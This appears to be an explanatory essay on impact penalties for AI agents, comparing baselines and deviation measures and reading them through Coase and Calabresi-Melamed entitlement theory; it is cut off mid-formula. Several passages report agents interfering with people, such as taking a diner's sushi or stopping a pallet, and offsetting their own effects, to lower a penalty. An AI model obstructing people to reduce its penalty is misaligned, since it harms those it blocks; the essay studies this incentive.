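# How the choice of baseline in AI impact measures allocates entitlements

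## How an impact penalty compares the world with a baseline

An impact measure is a method for discouraging an AI agent from changing the world. The designer subtracts an impact penalty from the agent's reward, and the penalty grows with the distance between the world's current state and a reference state, called the baseline. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers use the penalty because they can usually specify the task but find it much harder to list everything the agent should leave alone.

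Researchers mostly choose among three baselines: the state of the world when the agent started running, the state it would now be in if the agent had done nothing since then, and the state it would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. In engineering papers, they debate the choice in terms of incentives, asking what bad behavior each baseline encourages. But the baseline also determines which changes the agent is penalized for, so one can interpret the choice as allocating entitlements, protected positions that prevail when interests conflict.

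### The vase and the omelette

The standard example of the problem comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A cleaning robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also harm the carpet, the wiring or the cat, and it may not be feasible to list every disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues thought a general remedy was worth trying partly because they expected side effects to do harm on average, since a side effect disturbs a status quo that may already reflect what people want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that impact penalties in general rest on much the same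 assumption, that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and so a large change is probably for the worse.

The difficulty resembles the frame problem in classical AI, which is how to specify everything that an action does not change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues make this comparison in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), because in both cases someone would have to list far too many non-effects. Simple machines can cause side effects too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2020 survey, includes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. For language-model agents that operate software, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions, and labels that a server can use to mark a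 tool as read-only or destructive. Someone has to write those labels for each tool, and an impact penalty is an attempt to do without them.

A flat ban on irreversible change would protect the vase, but it would also forbid tasks that require such change. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare the vase with the eggs an agent must break to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, but the robot can walk round the vase if it takes a little longer, while nobody can make an omelette with whole eggs. They want the agent to avoid effects that the task does not require and to go ahead with those that it does. A penalty can allow this, because the agent can still make the omelette when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

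### What the agent pays

The definition of an impact penalty uses four terms. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An action is something the agent can do, and it leads from one state to the next. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total. The noop is the action of doing nothing, as if the agent were switched off for one step. A robot performs a noop by standing still. For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest an empty string in *Low-impact agency*.

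At each step the agent then receives

r(s, a) − β · d(sₜ; bₜ)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and bₜ is the baseline state at that time. The deviation measure d gives the difference between sₜ and bₜ as a number, which is zero when the two match in everything d measures. The multiplier β is the amount of task reward needed to offset one unit of deviation.

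This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of β. Delivering the box is worth 10 by the short route, which breaks the vase, and 9 by the detour. Making an omelette is worth 10, and not making one is worth 0. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each produce a deviation of 0.2, and the penalty counts each deviation once.

| β | Through the vase (detour: 9) | Omelette (none: 0) | What the agent does |
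|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 | 9.6 | Breaks the vase, makes the omelette |
| 20 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 | Takes the detour, makes the omelette |
| 60 | 10 − 12 = −2 | −2 | Takes the detour, makes no omelette |

Any β between 5 and 50 gives the behaviour the designer wants. The deviation measure does not distinguish necessary breakage from unnecessary breakage, and it penalises both equally. The agent treats them differently only because the alternatives differ in value. The vase is therefore safe only while the detour is worth enough to the agent. If the detour were worth 4 instead of 9, an agent with β at 20 would take the direct route and break the vase.

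In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) wrote the penalized goal as U = u − μR, where u is the original goal, R is the penalty and μ is the multiplier. They wanted u to have an upper bound and R to have none, because otherwise a powerful system might accept a large penalty in exchange for an even larger gain on its task. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call the multiplier λ and interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might misspecify what the designer wants.

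### Three baselines on one timeline

Suppose a designer switches on a household robot at noon and rewards it for airing the kitchen. The robot takes one action a minute. At noon the window is shut and a sandwich lies on the table. A person eats the sandwich at 12:10, and the robot opens the window at 12:20. At 12:30 the designer compares the kitchen, which now has an open window and no sandwich, with a baseline.

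| Baseline | Symbol | Definition | Kitchen in the baseline at 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The world when the agent was deployed | Sandwich on the table, window shut |
| Initial inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since deployment | No sandwich, window shut |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world as it would now be had the agent done nothing in place of its last action | No sandwich, window open |

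The number in brackets is the time from which the imagined agent does nothing. This is time 0 for initial inaction and one step ago for stepwise inaction.

The starting-state baseline came from work on reversibility, where researchers rewarded an agent for remaining able to return to where it began. This baseline only requires information about a state that once existed, whereas both inaction baselines require the agent to predict a world that did not happen.

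The initial inaction baseline goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, who compared the actual world with one in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. An idle machine differs slightly from no machine, since people may walk round it or talk to it, but later papers mostly use the idle version because a sequence of noops is easier to simulate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) still use the older idea in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where the threshold between beneficial and detrimental results is the value attained if nobody deploys an agent. However, they measure value by the designer's preferences, whereas an impact penalty measures change.

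Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in 2019. It guarantees that doing nothing incurs no penalty, and it penalizes an action only once. For example, the robot receives a penalty for opening the window at 12:20, and from 12:21 the open window is part of the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper, adopts the stepwise baseline for these two reasons. Because some effects arrive late, designers often add an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on.

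Each baseline also depends on an assumption, described by Turner and colleagues, about where a good state of affairs comes from. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent was switched on. One who uses initial inaction assumes that the processes under way at that point would arrange it well. Stepwise inaction allows for processes that keep rearranging the world in response to the agent's actions, including the reactions of people nearby.

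Names for the baselines vary. Naiff and Goel call the stepwise baseline "future inaction", and Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an "initial mode" and a "stepwise mode" of applying one default policy.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Computing an impact penalty requires both a baseline and a way to measure how far the actual kitchen is from the imagined one. Counting displaced objects is a poor way to measure this, because a chair moved an inch would count as much as a smashed vase.

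Relative reachability (RR), the deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures lost options by averaging how much harder states are to reach from the current state than from the baseline.

d(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max( R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

The sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. In the discounted version, it is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is slightly below 1, so distant states count as less reachable. If the environment is partly random, R becomes an expected value. The 2018 text uses a sum instead of an average, but rescaling β can offset the difference.

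An example from the same paper is a room with two vases, which has four possible states: both whole, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. From the baseline, where both are whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks the right vase as well, it can no longer reach three, and the deviation rises to 3/4 = 0.75. Under the older reversibility test, the agent would receive the maximum penalty for breaking the left vase and no further penalty for breaking the right, because the first breakage already makes it impossible to return to the baseline.

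Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals: an action has a large impact if it changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The designer supplies these auxiliary goals as reward functions, and they need not include whatever the designer really wants. For goal number i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect towards that goal if it took action a now and acted as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for the noop, the penalty is

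Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus λ times this penalty divided by a scaling term, commonly Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the size of the deduction doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, arranging flowers in the vase and reaching the door. If the robot does nothing, the attainable values are 8 and 10. If it walks through the vase, they are 0 and 11. The penalty is 8 + 1 = 9 and the scaling term is 18, so the agent receives the task reward minus λ × 0.5. The penalty includes 1 for getting nearer the door because AUP takes the absolute difference, which counts gains as well as losses, whereas RR truncates the difference and counts only losses.

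### Two choices inside one penalty

The noop in the AUP formula sets the baseline as what would follow if the agent did nothing in its present state, which is called stepwise inaction. AUP as published therefore combines a baseline with a way of measuring deviation from it, as earlier methods also did. Reversibility methods used the starting state as the baseline and measured how difficult it was to get back to it. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world without the AI as the baseline, and one of their candidate measures compared millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

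In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues took the packages apart. They pointed out that a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and argued that existing methods combined them badly. Their 2018 text compares the starting state with initial inaction; a later version adds stepwise inaction and pairs all three baselines with several measures. Turner and colleagues followed the same division, and Lindner and colleagues built their review on it, with the multiplier as a further choice. The division also shows how close RR and AUP are. Both fit the form

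d(sₜ; bₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · f( Vᵢ(bₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ) )

where Vᵢ is how well the agent can do at goal i from a given state, wᵢ is a weight and f decides whether gains count. For RR there is one goal per state, namely to reach it.

The baseline and the measure are separate choices, so we can fix the measure and change only the baseline. Let d be a crude measure, the number of things in the kitchen that differ from the baseline. At 12:30 the robot's deviation is 2 from the starting state (sandwich and window), 1 from initial inaction (window) and 0 from stepwise inaction.

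### Interference and offsetting

An agent that pays for deviation has a reason to reduce it, and it need not do so by working more carefully.

With the starting-state baseline, the robot can save itself a charge by taking the sandwich away before the person eats it. This is interference: stopping other people's actions or natural processes in order to lower the penalty, not to do the task. Krakovna and colleagues use the same case, a human whose food the agent removes, and in 2020 they turned the idea into a test. Delete the task reward, so that only the side-effects term remains, and let π′ be the default policy, such as always doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some other policy π does better from the start:

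W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

where W is the discounted total that the agent can expect from the side-effects term alone. In plain words, an agent with no job to do should have no reason to get up. The kitchen robot fails the test under the starting-state baseline, because even with no airing to do it would gain by guarding the sandwich. Under initial inaction it passes, since standing still reproduces the baseline exactly.

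Offsetting means undoing one's own earlier effect to bring the world back towards the baseline. With initial inaction as the baseline, the robot opens the window, collects its reward, and then has a reason to shut the window again, because it incurs a penalty for every minute the window stays open. In Krakovna's slides from a 2019 talk, on the Future of Life Institute's website, an agent rescues a vase from a dog and then undoes the rescue. The interference test does not detect offsetting, since an agent with no task has nothing to undo.

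Lindner and colleagues attribute the problem to designers rewarding a sign that the task is complete, here an open window, but not the consequence that made the task worth doing, here fresh air. The agent is then penalized for the fresh air and gets no reward for it. They do not want to rule out all offsetting, because a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should shut it on the way out. They distinguish undoing a step that was only a means to the task, which is usually welcome, from undoing what the task was for. But shutting the door and shutting the kitchen window lower the penalty in the same way, by moving the world nearer the baseline.

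## Why measuring harm requires a prior view of who is entitled to what

An impact penalty penalizes the agent for a change as though the agent alone had caused it. But many of the changes people object to take two parties to produce, and anyone who names one of them as the source of the harm has already sided with the other. Economists and lawyers have argued about this for more than sixty years, mostly over smoke, noise and straying cattle, and their vocabulary helps show what a designer decides by choosing a baseline.

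### The confectioner and the doctor

The economist Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that restraining one business to protect another harms the business that is restrained. He therefore thought that the usual question, how to restrain the business that does the harm, was the wrong one. Somebody has to decide which of the two may harm the other, and he thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

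His best-known example is Sturges v Bridgman, an English case of 1879. Whitney's *Coase cases* reprints his account of it. A confectioner in Wigmore Street used two mortars and pestles in his business, one of which had been in use there for over 60 years and the other for over 26. A doctor moved into neighbouring premises in Wimpole Street, and for eight years the machinery did him no harm. Then he built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the confectioner's kitchen, where the noise and vibration stopped him from listening to his patients' chests. He sued, and the court granted an injunction ordering the confectioner to stop.

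The injunction protected the doctor's work at the expense of the confectioner's, and the opposite ruling would have done the reverse. Coase pointed out that the machinery would have disturbed nobody if the doctor had put his consulting room somewhere else. The disturbance would also have been avoided if the confectioner had not run his machinery.

Whether the doctor or the confectioner seems to have changed things depends on the comparison. Both men could work before the doctor built his consulting room, so compared with that earlier street, his building made the difference. If the comparison is instead a street where the confectioner kept quiet, the cause was his machinery. The confectioner's sixty years of pounding did not help him in court, because the judges held that it was not a nuisance, meaning an unlawful interference with a neighbour's use of land, until the doctor built the room.

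The two men could still have bargained after the judgment. If the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have offered him money to stop.

### A third steer

Coase used a numerical example to show what such bargains can achieve. A cattle-raiser and a farmer work neighbouring land with no fence between them, and the crop sells for $1 a ton. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3 tons and three destroy 6, so the third steer adds $3 of damage a year.

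If the cattle-raiser must pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If he need not pay, the farmer would give him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he forgoes that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The liability rule affects which of them ends up richer, but not how many steers graze.

This result requires bargaining to cost nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up terms and check that the other side keeps to them. The table adds invented figures to his example. The third steer is worth either $2 or $4 a year to the cattle-raiser after his other costs. A bargain costs nothing in one column and $1.50 in the other. The farmer can forbid the steer if he holds the entitlement; otherwise, the cattle-raiser can graze it without paying.

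| Worth of third steer | Who is entitled | Bargaining is free | A bargain costs $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Farmer | No third steer | No third steer |
| $2 | Cattle-raiser | No third steer (farmer pays $2 to $3) | Steer grazes, $1 wasted |
| $4 | Farmer | Steer grazes (cattle-raiser pays $3 to $4) | No third steer, $1 wasted |
| $4 | Cattle-raiser | Steer grazes | Steer grazes |

In the two middle rows, an agreement would gain the pair $1, but bargaining would cost them $1.50, so they don't make one. The number of steers in the last column depends only on who held the entitlement at the start, whereas with free bargaining it depends only on what the third steer is worth.

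Economists later turned Coase's case of costless bargaining into the Coase theorem. Frischmann and Marciano (2014), in *Understanding The Problem of Social Cost*, argue that this reverses his meaning, since he wanted economists to compare real arrangements, all of which have costs. Coase also noted that even costless bargaining needs a starting point, because people cannot trade rights until they know who holds them. A household robot and the person in its way are in a worse position than anyone in the table because they cannot bargain at all.

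### Liberties and claims

In 1913 the jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished two senses in which a person can be entitled to do something. She has a liberty to do it if she has no duty to refrain. She has a claim if somebody else owes her a duty, for example a duty not to get in her way, and she can have a liberty without having a claim.

If the person in the kitchen has only a liberty to eat the sandwich, she wrongs nobody by eating it, but the robot also wrongs nobody by putting it out of her reach first. If she also has a claim against obstruction, the robot must leave the sandwich where it is.

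Fennell's *Property and Half-Torts* (2007) uses the distinction to correct loose talk of a factory's "entitlement to pollute". A factory that wins its case has only a liberty to carry on the activity that produces the fumes. It has no claim that the fumes reach anybody's lungs, so a neighbour who shuts the windows to keep them out breaches no duty.

An impact penalty can impose something like a duty on the agent, but on nobody else, because only the agent is penalized. If the robot is penalized for taking the sandwich away, the person has something close to a claim against it. If the penalty is the same whatever the robot does about the sandwich, she has only a liberty to eat it, and whoever reaches the table first gets it. If the robot is penalized when she eats, it gains by obstructing her, even though she still does no wrong by eating.

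### Consent and payment

The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe setting entitlements as the first job of any legal system. When two people's interests conflict, the state must decide which one prevails. Otherwise the stronger or shrewder one will win. They give three kinds of reason for favouring one side: economic efficiency, the distribution of wealth, and a remaining category they call "other justice reasons". The distributional effects can be large. A society that gives everyone the right to make noise makes a person who wants to make noise richer than a hermit who loves silence, even if both start with the same money.

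The state must also decide how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or other public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Calabresi and Melamed add inalienable entitlements, which the holder may not sell.

For a factory and one neighbour, the two decisions give four possible rules.

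| | Consent needed (property rule) | Payment suffices (liability rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour entitled | The factory stops unless the neighbour agrees to the smoke | The factory may smoke but pays damages |
| Factory entitled | The factory may smoke unless the neighbour buys it out | The neighbour may stop the smoke but compensates the factory |

The doctor in Sturges v Bridgman got the protection in the top left cell. Calabresi and Melamed thought earlier writers had missed the bottom right cell. Suppose a factory burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and dirties the air of a rich district. If the homeowners can force the factory to burn better coal but must pay for it, the air improves and the workers keep their jobs.

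Liability rules are useful when consent is too hard to obtain. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, 1,000 people own parcels of land that they value at $8,000 each, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for a park there. The park would be worth $10 million and cost $8 million. It may never be built, because some owners will hold out for a share of the extra $2 million and some townspeople will pretend not to want it to avoid paying. Under a liability rule, the town can take the land at a set price and build the park, though it may underpay owners who are sentimentally attached to their land.

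Calabresi and Melamed would not let a thief simply pay a set price for what he stole, because that price is only an estimate. His willingness to pay it does not prove that the thing was worth more to him than to its owner. The criminal law therefore adds a penalty to deter people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them.

### The penalty as a price

A hard constraint on an AI agent resembles a property rule. If the designer forbids a robot to break a vase, no amount of task reward makes breaking it worthwhile. The resemblance is closest when the vase's owner can lift the ban by consenting. A ban that nobody can lift is more like an inalienability rule.

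A penalty scaled by β resembles a liability rule in which the designer sets the damages. With β at 20, the penalty for the vase in the earlier example equals 4 points of task reward, and the owner has no veto if the short route gains the robot more than that.

This comparison is an interpretation of the formula, and Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues do not make it. It also fails in some important respects. For example, an impact penalty reduces the agent's reward but gives nothing to the owner of the vase. The penalty is therefore closer to a tax on a factory than to a requirement that the factory compensate its neighbours. Coase distinguished the two because the proceeds of the tax do not go to the people who breathe the smoke.

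Coase's objection to such a tax also applies here. Suppose that smoke does $100 of damage a year, that the factory could prevent it for $90, and that the neighbours could avoid it for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A tax of $100 makes the factory spend $90 when $40 would have been enough, because only the factory has a reason to economise. Similarly, a penalty weighted by β can make the robot take a long detour when the owner could have put the vase on a shelf. Coase added that a taxed producer tries "not so much to reduce the damage as to reduce the tax payments", and a robot that interferes is likewise trying to reduce its penalty more than the damage.

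The penalty is a weaker guide to anyone's loss than court damages are. A court that awards damages at least tries to value what the particular owner lost, whereas a designer chooses the penalty weight β to make the agent behave well overall. The agent receives the same penalty for breaking an heirloom as for breaking a cheap vase unless the deviation measure distinguishes them.

I think the most serious failure is that the parties cannot bargain, which is hard to see from the formula alone. The owner cannot offer the robot anything to take the detour, and the robot cannot ask what the vase is worth to her. If the designer gives the entitlement to the wrong party, no later trade will correct the mistake. Where trade is this difficult, Calabresi and Melamed would, on efficiency grounds, put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. That is often a reason to penalize the agent, since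 a designer can reprogram a robot more easily than retrain a household, but it does not determine the baseline from which to measure the penalty.

### A test for each conflict

Only the agent is penalized, so its possible actions show whom the penalty protects. When two parties want different things from the same object or event, the penalty works against the party whose interest the penalized actions would serve. The other party holds the entitlement as long as the task reward does not outweigh the penalty. When a person's interest conflicts with the agent's task, the other party is whoever set the task.

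Suppose two people share the kitchen. One wants to eat the sandwich at 12:10, and the other has saved it for supper. The robot can do nothing or lock the sandwich in a cupboard, and the deviation measure records only whether the sandwich still exists.

| Baseline | Conduct that raises the penalty | Whom it would have served | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (sandwich exists) | Standing by | The one who wants to eat now | The one saving it for supper |
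| Initial inaction (sandwich eaten) | Locking it away | The one saving it for supper | The one who wants to eat now |

The designer settles the dispute by choosing a baseline, and neither calculation takes into account who bought the sandwich. If a third baseline gave both courses of action the same penalty, the two people would have bare liberties with respect to the robot.

### Whether harm has a direction

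If Coase was wrong about reciprocity, a designer might be able to first find out who caused a harm and then assign the charge to them. But his view still has defenders, such as Miceli (2024), whose *Reciprocal Causation* builds an account of tort and criminal law on the idea that harm has no definite "arrow of causation".

The main reply comes from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, whose 1973 article *A Theory of Strict Liability* defends the rule that a person who causes harm is in principle liable for it, however careful he was. Coase counts as a cause anything without which the harm would not have happened. Epstein instead starts from ordinary statements such as "A hit B", in which A and B have different roles even though B had to be there to be hit. *Richard Epstein and the Cold War in Torts* (2011) interprets the article as a theory of wrongs built on paradigm cases of causing harm,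 and as importantly different from theories based on negligence. Epstein later argued in *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law* that his conception of causation was logically possible and workable in practice.

This reply clearly implies that a robot should be penalized for taking a sandwich out of someone's hand, because the robot acted on her and her wish to eat was not part of the cause. The robot should not be penalized when she eats the sandwich, because it did not cause that. A penalty based on causation in this sense would give the robot no reason to guard the table.

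A robot that stands in a doorway is a harder case, because it has not hit anybody. The extract in Whitney includes a case about blocking, Bryant v Lefever, from the late 1870s. Two houses of about the same height had stood side by side for decades. In 1876 the owners of one rebuilt it with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof. This stopped air from circulating freely, so their neighbour's chimneys smoked whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the award. Lord Justice Bramwell held that the neighbour had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires so close to the wall. Coase replied that the wall and the fires caused it together, and that the judges could blame the fires alone only by taking the wall as given. The baseline in an impact penalty likewise fixes what the designer takes as given.

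In Bass v Gregory (1890), the owner of a yard had stopped up a well that ventilated the cellar of a public house, and the court made him reopen it. The judge held that the public house had a right to the air because it had passed through a defined channel for more than forty years. The defendants in both cases had cut off a neighbour's air. The judges distinguished the cases by who had a right to the air, so they had to settle that right before they could say who had wronged whom.

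Epstein's side can answer that property boundaries determine who is harming whom. Fennell cites two critics of reciprocity, Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, who base their version of the argument on the fact that property rights hold against everyone. That would explain why vibrations entering a consulting room count as the confectioner's doing. But a boundary is itself an entitlement, and inside a shared kitchen there may be no boundary. Whether the robot is obstructing the person or she is barging into the robot depends on whether she had a claim to pass.

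Coase would have the designer compare the harm to the person if the robot delays her with the harm to the robot's task if it moves out of her way. If the robot is carrying a pan of boiling water and she can easily walk round the table, she should give way.

Another criticism is that talk of reciprocity hides domination. If A harms B by acting and B harms A by objecting, then a person who refuses to be pushed around counts as harming others. This symmetry leaves out who can get their way without help. Fennell cites Jeanne Schroeder's feminist critique of Calabresi and Melamed for the point that a homeowner needs the state to enforce an entitlement to clean air, whereas a factory can keep polluting without the state's help. Wealth tilts the bargaining too. Calabresi and Melamed accept that what people will pay for silence may depend on how rich they are. Brian Simpson made a related attack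 in 1996 on Coase's use of Sturges v Bridgman. According to Campbell and Klaes (2016), in *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?*, Simpson wanted to expose ethical as well as theoretical shortcomings in the whole approach.

This criticism applies directly to an agent that blocks a person. A robot can stay in a doorway without anyone's help, but the person can get past only if she can push it aside or reach its switch. If the designer penalizes the robot for obstructing her, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh the penalty, and she will receive no compensation. A designer who accepted the criticism would instead impose a hard constraint against blocking anyone without that person's consent. Without exceptions, that constraint would also forbid the robot to keep a toddler away from a hot stove. Somebody would have to write the exceptions, and designers turned to impact penalties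 because they could not write such lists in full.

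## The starting-state baseline: protecting the world as it was at switch-on

The starting-state baseline stays fixed. The designer records the kitchen at noon, with the sandwich on the table, and the formula penalizes the robot for any difference from that record for as long as it runs. After the person eats the sandwich at 12:10, the robot cannot bring it back, so the formula, which doesn't account for who ate it, penalizes the robot every minute from then on.

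Suppose the deviation measure is undiscounted RR and tracks only whether the sandwich exists. At noon the robot can reach both possible states. After 12:10 it can reach only one, so the deviation is 0.5. With β at 2, the robot loses 1 point a minute, or about 20 points by 12:30. If it moves the sandwich to a high shelf at 12:09, it incurs no penalty, because it could always put the sandwich back, and it loses only a minute or so of airing the kitchen. A robot that can predict what she is about to do will therefore move the sandwich.

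In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called a penalty on distance from the initial state "very naive", because the agent would not only avoid making changes itself but also resist natural changes and the actions of other agents. Turner and colleagues add the example of a clock, whose moving hands take the room further from its starting state. The Alignment Forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* calls such an agent clingy and blames the problem partly on designers who model other agents as mere objects in the world.

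### Agents that practice alone

The baseline makes more sense in the setting it came from. A robot learning a skill attempts the same task many times, and someone has to put everything back between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to do the resetting. The system learns to estimate how well that policy could restore the scene from any state, and it aborts an attempt that is about to enter an irreversible one.

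Later methods pursue the same aim in different ways. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a human resets the environment on request and labels which recent states were irreversible. While the agent is in such a state, it receives a constant reward slightly below the task's minimum reward. *Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps a running estimate of how reversible each action is, based on a fixed number of recent transitions, and adds an explicit rollback so that the agent can undo mistakes. It criticizes earlier methods for lacking a rollback and for applying one threshold to every situation.

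If nobody else is changing the scene, the agent causes every difference from the starting state, and the baseline raises no question about whose interest should prevail. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, suggested a penalty that discourages the agent from taking irreversible actions. As worded, that penalty covers only the agent's own actions. Once other people are also changing the scene, a penalty based on distance from the starting state counts their changes too.

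### The sushi belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when someone besides the agent is present in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the later version of their text on RR. Their Sushi environment is a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry diner eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can go around the dish or step into the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

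They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each combination they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best over the last 100 episodes. The agent never saw its performance score, which measured how well it did what the designers wanted. A score of 1 meant reaching the goal without touching the dish, and 0 meant taking the dish from the diner.

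| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Does not interfere | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Attainable utility | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt before the diner could eat it, whether deviation was measured by RR or by attainable utility (AUP's deviation measure, used here without AUP's usual baseline). Neither counting gains as well as losses nor discounting distant states made much difference.

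An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone. The diner would therefore have been better off if the designers had never added the penalty. Searching over β could not help, because both routes earn the same 50 points in the same time, so even a tiny penalty favors the route through the dish. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is. If reaching the dish took the agent far out of its way, an agent with a small enough β would leave it alone.

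### Why unreachability does not interfere

Unreachability is the older reversibility test written as a penalty, 1 − R(sₜ; s₀), with R as in the RR formula. In the Sushi environment, the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so R is 0 and the penalty stays at its maximum of 1. Taking the dish therefore doesn't lower the penalty. A constant penalty of β per step only gives the agent an incentive to finish sooner.

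Adding a candle to the kitchen shows how much this result depends on the layout. The candle burns down soon after noon, and the robot cannot prevent it. The kitchen has four possible states, because the candle is either whole or burnt and the sandwich is either there or gone. At noon, the robot can reach all four.

| Kitchen | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Candle whole, sandwich there | 0 | 0 |
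| Candle whole, sandwich gone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Candle burnt, sandwich there | 1 | 0.5 |
| Candle burnt, sandwich gone | 1 | 0.75 |

Once the candle has burnt down, guarding the sandwich does not lower the penalty for a robot using unreachability, but it still lowers the penalty for a robot using RR by 0.25 a minute. If there is no candle, guarding the sandwich cuts the unreachability penalty from 1 to 0, a larger reduction than under RR. Unreachability therefore protects the diner only when something else, such as the burnt candle, has already made the starting state impossible to restore. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues expect reversibility methods to interfere in general, even though this one passed the sushi belt test.

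The same insensitivity is a drawback in another of their gridworlds, where the agent must push a box out of its way and any push is irreversible. The agent using unreachability gets the maximum penalty whichever way it pushes, so it takes the short route and jams the box in a corner. RR and attainable utility avoid this because they also penalize losses after the first one. On the sushi belt, that sensitivity gives the agent a reason to take the dish.

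### The pallet

Turner and colleagues found the same fault in 2019 with a different layout and kind of agent. In their Interference test, a pallet moves left towards a human and stops if the agent touches it. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 2 on a hidden score if it stops the pallet. They compare the test to a factory where a robot should not impede the workers.

The starting-state agent, which used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and planned nine steps ahead, went out of its way to stop the pallet. The other six agents all left the pallet alone, including an ordinary agent with no penalty and a version of AUP that differed only in using the initial inaction baseline. Poor prediction cannot explain the failure, because the planning agents had perfect models of the environment. The starting-state agent foresaw that the pallet would arrive and had a reason to prevent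 it.

Both tests are tiny and built to expose this incentive. Changing only the baseline removes the interference, which is good evidence that the starting-state baseline causes it. The tests provide little evidence about how often a robot in a real factory would have both the opportunity and a reason to stop a pallet.

### The case for the status quo

The best argument for the starting state is that people had already arranged the world well, which is the assumption Turner and colleagues found behind it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) worked out how much a robot could learn from that arrangement. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking about the room and the vase is still whole, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

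Their method estimates what Alice wants by simulating what she might have done before the robot arrived. Each state has features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and Alice's reward is θᵀf(s), where θ is a list of weights saying how much she likes or dislikes each feature. The probability of finding the room as it is, given a set of weights, is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

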